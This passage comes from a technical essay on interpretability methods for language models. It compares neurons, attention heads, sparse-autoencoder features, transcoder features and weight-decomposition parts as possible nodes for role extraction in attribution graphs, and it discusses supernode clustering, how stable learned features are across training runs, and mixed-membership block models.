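The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues saw this in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored the four most important ones as two pairs of opposites. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

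Neurons 1 and 2 do the same thing for feature A and nearly opposite things for B and C. If each feature occurs alone equally often, the correlation between the two neurons' activities is zero. The inner products of their incoming and outgoing weights are also zero, so neighbourhood pattern similarity detects no similarity between them. But on texts with only A, either neuron's activity could replace the other's without changing the output.

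Putting them in one group would be no better. If we replaced both activities with their average, B and C would each give −0.35, and the network could no longer distinguish B from C.

### Heads that share jobs

The same situation can arise in attention when a layer has too few heads. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trains a single attention layer on several prediction tasks at once. With twice as many heads as tasks, each task gets its own pair of heads, and role extraction could in principle find the pairs. With three heads for two tasks, all three heads contribute to both tasks.

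Kadem and Zheng cite a head in a four-layer transformer language model that serves several functions depending on context. Removing such a head disrupts all of its functions, so the damage shows that the head matters but not which function it serves. Kadem and Zheng add that each head seems to serve more functions in larger models.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes attention in terms of smaller units, each with its own rule for where to look and what to copy. About a quarter of the units it learned extend over several heads. The paper also cites an earlier study that left more than 90 percent of GPT-2's heads uninterpreted, but that is weaker evidence against using heads as nodes, because a head with a single job can also be hard to interpret. Induction seems to be an exception, since a single head usually performs most of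 it. Heads may therefore be suitable nodes for some functions but not others.

### Learning better units

If neurons mix features, we can try to recover the features first and use those as nodes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to do this. It turns a vector $\mathbf{h}$ of a model's activity into a longer list $\mathbf{z}$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

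$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ as close to $\mathbf{h}$ as possible, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active entries in $\mathbf{z}$ small. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature.

In the example, an autoencoder with the three rows as its directions and ReLU as $\sigma$ would encode a text with only A as (1, 0, 0) and reconstruct the activity exactly. It would encode a text with both A and B as (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the reconstructed vector would be half as long as it should be.

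A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts the output of a block of neurons from the block's input, so it can take the block's place. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the outputs of the neurons in that layer and all later layers. The paper's largest transcoder for an 18-layer model has 10 million features. When it replaced all the model's neurons, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50 percent of test prompts. The original model got these prompts right with less than 80 percent confidence, so easier text would probably give a higher figure.

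### Attribution graphs and supernodes

An attribution graph describes how such features produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features at each position in the text, the input tokens, the possible next tokens, and the errors that the transcoder makes. Adding the errors back makes the outputs match the original model exactly. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

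$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect on $t$ of one unit of that activity. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt. The edges into a feature then add up to its total input before the activation function.

Heads appear in this graph only inside the edges, where they move information from one position to another, and not as nodes. The graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did, so grouping the nodes can't reveal which heads share a function.

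In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote that word's first letter, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90 percent of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

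Researchers therefore group features that seem to play similar roles into supernodes. To do this by hand, they read the texts on which each feature is most active, check which next tokens it promotes, and follow its edges. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the groups include "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". One graph can take one to two hours by hand, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

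### Grouping features automatically

Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group features. It describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges or drops groups. How fine the groups are depends on the prompt. For the Dallas prompt, several neighbouring states might share a group while Texas has its own.

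They scored the groups with two tests. In one, a language model receives a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and picks the feature that belongs. In the other, it receives ten texts and picks the five that activate a feature in the group.

| Groups | Right feature | Right texts |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Made by GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
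| Made by GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The higher scores in the middle column are partly circular, because GPT-5 mini formed its groups from the same kind of feature descriptions that the test uses. People also consider edges and positions, which can't raise the score on this test. The comparison on the texts is fairer, and there the two kinds of group are about equally good. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate step in 97. On arithmetic, its groups were too coarse to capture the known steps.

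Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, come much closer to role extraction, because they group nodes by their connections. Their nodes are neurons, but the method would also work with learned features. For each neuron, they calculate how much of its activity comes from each input token and how much it adds to the score of each likely output. They compare two neurons' lists of inputs by cosine similarity, which gives $p$, and do the same for their outputs, which gives $q$. After setting negative values to zero, they combine the two with a harmonic mean:

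$$S = \frac{2pq}{p + q}$$

$S$ is high only if both similarities are high. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, $S$ is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same tokens but have opposite effects on the output, $q$ is negative and $S$ is zero. The method averages $S$ over the prompts in which both neurons appear, then clusters the result.

There is no agreed standard for a good supernode, so Arora and colleagues chose three measures. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high if nodes resemble their own group more than the nearest other group. The other two measure how uneven the group sizes are and what percentage of pairs within groups have opposite effects on every output. On the questions about capitals, with 64 groups, their method had a silhouette score of 0.19 and no opposed pairs. K-means on the same data scored 0.02, with 10.3 percent of pairs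 opposed and much more uneven groups. One variant had a higher silhouette score, 0.27, but 5.2 percent of its pairs were opposed, so the measures can conflict. Even 0.27 is low, which suggests that the neurons don't fall into clearly separate roles.

Arora and colleagues also switched off whole groups. Switching off one labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 percent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. This shows that the group matters, but its members may still perform different functions.

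The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes another method, which groups features by how they respond to a set of extra prompts. The paper on this method, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), compares these groups only with matched random ones, because the field has no standard clustering method to use as a baseline. Its tests cover only questions with two factual steps, so it is unclear how well the method works on other tasks.

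### Which equivalence supernodes satisfy

Groups made from descriptions need not satisfy any graph equivalence. Two features about Texas may have similar descriptions even if one gets its input from "Dallas" and the other from "state". If the grouping doesn't use the edges, the groups will match a graph equivalence only by chance.

The groups in *ADAG* come closest to structural equivalence, but in a simplified graph where each neuron connects directly to the input tokens and the outputs. Two neurons with identical lists have the same sources and targets in that graph. They can still have entirely different neighbours in the full graph, because each entry in a list adds up the effects of many paths.

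They don't meet the definition of regular equivalence, which would allow two nodes to have different sources and targets as long as those sources and targets have matching roles. A neuron that recalls Texas and one that recalls Ohio perform the same step, but if they never appear in the same prompt, their similarity is zero.

An equitable partition would be the most useful, because its equal totals would justify replacing each group with a single node. In an attribution graph, the totals that a feature receives from the groups add up to its input, so it would be easy to measure how much these totals differ between features in the same supernode, as Scholkemper and Schaub do for ordinary graphs. None of the scores above measures this, so a supernode graph may summarize the steps well without being a smaller network that performs them.

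### How reliable learned features are

A more basic objection is that the features depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in another run fell from 91.8 percent when the autoencoder had 512 features to 87.0 percent with 4,096 and 54.5 percent with 32,768. If two runs give different nodes, a role found in one graph may have no counterpart in the other.

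Gerasimov and colleagues reply that the features that don't reappear across runs matter less. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features appeared in either nearly all the runs or very few. Removing stable features harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

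Different runs find different unstable features, but together the features from each run span much the same subspace, so they are not just noise. The autoencoders seem to describe this subspace with different axes, much as the same query and key weights can be written in different bases. If so, a group of unstable features could be easier to reproduce than any of its members, which is a good reason to compare groups across runs instead of single features.

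Features also split as the dictionary grows, so a broad feature in a small transcoder may become several narrower ones in a larger transcoder. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features and found that 57 percent of the smaller one's features had more than one match in the larger one. Role extraction might merge these fragments again, but the number of nodes that share a role would then depend partly on the transcoder's dictionary size. However, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 73 percent of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoder had a match in every larger autoencoder.

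Attribution graphs represent reconstruction errors as error nodes. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can show that the errors affected the answer but not what caused them.

Interference creates edges that have no function. In the earlier example, the reader for A has an effective weight of 1 from feature A and −0.5 from each of the other two features, and the readers for B and C follow the same pattern. The graph from features to readers therefore has all nine possible edges, six of which are interference. Replacing neurons with features makes the nodes cleaner but leaves the graph as dense as before.

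Attribution graphs avoid most of these edges by including only what is active on one prompt. If only A is present, B, C and their readers are inactive, so only the edge from A to its reader remains. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, and they consider interference a central obstacle to understanding a model beyond single examples. But each prompt needs a new graph, so role extraction finds roles in one computation, not in the network as originally intended.

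Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether learned features are necessary. Neurons had looked worse than learned features in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the combined output of each block of neurons instead of the activity of single neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from single neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the combined outputs. With a better way of estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly, which is comparable to the result with autoencoder features.

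Neurons have no reconstruction error and don't change with a dictionary's size. But a small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it has only one function. The same neuron could help with verbs in one text and do something unrelated in another. The result supports using neurons as nodes in a graph of one task, but not in a single graph of everything the network does.

### Splitting the weights

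Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activity. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, showed that it could recover known mechanisms in toy models. The 2026 study extends it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^\top$$

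Each part reads one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes one direction, $\mathbf{u}_c$. There can be more parts than neurons. The two-neuron example has three parts, one for each feature, and both neurons belong to all three.

A matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways, so training favours parts that the model can often do without. A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each part, from 0 to 1, at each position in a text. The method then multiplies each part by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. It chooses these numbers partly at random and partly by searching for the combination that changes the output most. Training also favours solutions in which few parts are important at once.

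Requiring every combination to work discourages the splitting that affects transcoders. If the method replaced one mechanism with many narrow versions and called only one of them important on each text, switching the others back on would make the output too strong, and the decomposition would fail the test. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Their main decomposition, counted by a different rule, uses about 10,000 parts, with an average of 205 important at each position.

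The results on attention heads suggest that single heads may not be the right nodes. In the second layer, one head gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token, so someone studying individual heads would label it a previous-token head. But the part of the query weights responsible for this behaviour is spread across several heads. Removing that part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The same query part also works with another key part, which detects punctuation and other boundaries in the text, again across several heads.

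The heads that share this previous-token behaviour attend to the same position but seem to copy different information from it. The directions they read from overlap about as little as random ones, or slightly less, though Bushnaq and colleagues call the evidence weak. Grouping heads by attention patterns would therefore join them, while grouping by output-value weights would separate them, and each grouping would correctly describe part of what the heads do.

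Some parts nearly share a role. One key part responds to "it" and another mainly to "there", and both work with the same query part, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". The same four value parts are most often important alongside each key part, but a fifth goes with only one of them. In a graph of parts, the two key parts would be nearly, but not exactly, structurally equivalent.

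Bushnaq and colleagues found this pair by inspection and did not run role extraction. Their clustering method groups parts that are often important at the same position, so it finds parts that work together, as a search for communities would. It could even miss the connection between the query and key parts of an induction head, because they may act at different positions.

The decomposition also has weaknesses. With only the important parts switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 percent of its training. The outputs are moderately robust to a short search for damaging combinations, but a longer search breaks them completely. Some parts seem to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input is positive or negative.

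Splitting the weights into parts also gives different results from run to run. The average cosine similarity between a part's direction and its best match in another run was 0.48 for writing and 0.52 for reading, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained to imitate each layer scored 0.81, and cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61. When trained on the model's final output, as the parts are, they scored 0.44 and 0.35 respectively. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, role extraction would have no single correct set of nodes to start from.

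### Letting a node have several roles

We can also keep neurons and heads as nodes and allow each to have more than one role. In a mixed-membership block model, each node has a list of shares $\pi_u$ that adds up to 1. *A Tensor Approach to Learning Mixed Membership Community Models* (2013) gives the probability of an edge from $u$ to $v$ as

$$\Pr(\text{edge from } u \text{ to } v) = \pi_u^\top P\, \pi_v$$

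where $P$ contains the probabilities for each pair of roles. If every node has a single role, this is the ordinary stochastic block model.

Suppose heads with one role connect to $v$ with probability 0.8 and heads with another role connect to it with probability 0.2. A head that belongs half to each role would connect with probability 0.5. An ordinary block model might assign such heads to a third role, while a mixed-membership model represents them as a combination of the two existing roles.

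*Mixed membership stochastic blockmodels* (2007) applies the idea to friendships among students and to protein interactions, aiming to learn what the proteins do. Learned weights vary in size rather than being just present or absent, and *Mixed membership distribution-free model* (2021) handles weighted edges by applying a similar formula to their average weight. It covers only undirected graphs, so a network of heads would need a directed version.

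No one seems to have published an attempt to fit a mixed-membership block model to the weights of a trained neural network. The head graph of GPT-2 small would be a reasonable place to try it. L10H7, the Negative Name Mover that also scores high as an induction head, would be a good test case. A useful model should give it a share in both roles.

The standard model fits superposition poorly, however, because its shares can't be negative. In the earlier example, neurons 1 and 2 contribute equally to feature A but with opposite signs to B. Non-negative factorisations such as the one in RolX have the same limitation when their entries represent membership. Parameter decomposition doesn't, because the entries of $\mathbf{u}_c$ or $\mathbf{v}_c$ that belong to a neuron or head show how much it takes part in $c$ and can have either sign. We can therefore read parameter decomposition as a form of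 overlapping role extraction that has already been tried on real weights, although it uses the model's behaviour as well as its wiring.

Overlapping roles are also harder to identify. If every head has a share in every role, we can usually change the roles slightly, adjust the shares and the matrix $P$ to compensate, and predict exactly the same edges. Heads with only one role help determine what that role is, so the method would work best in a network where some heads still specialise, as induction heads seem to.
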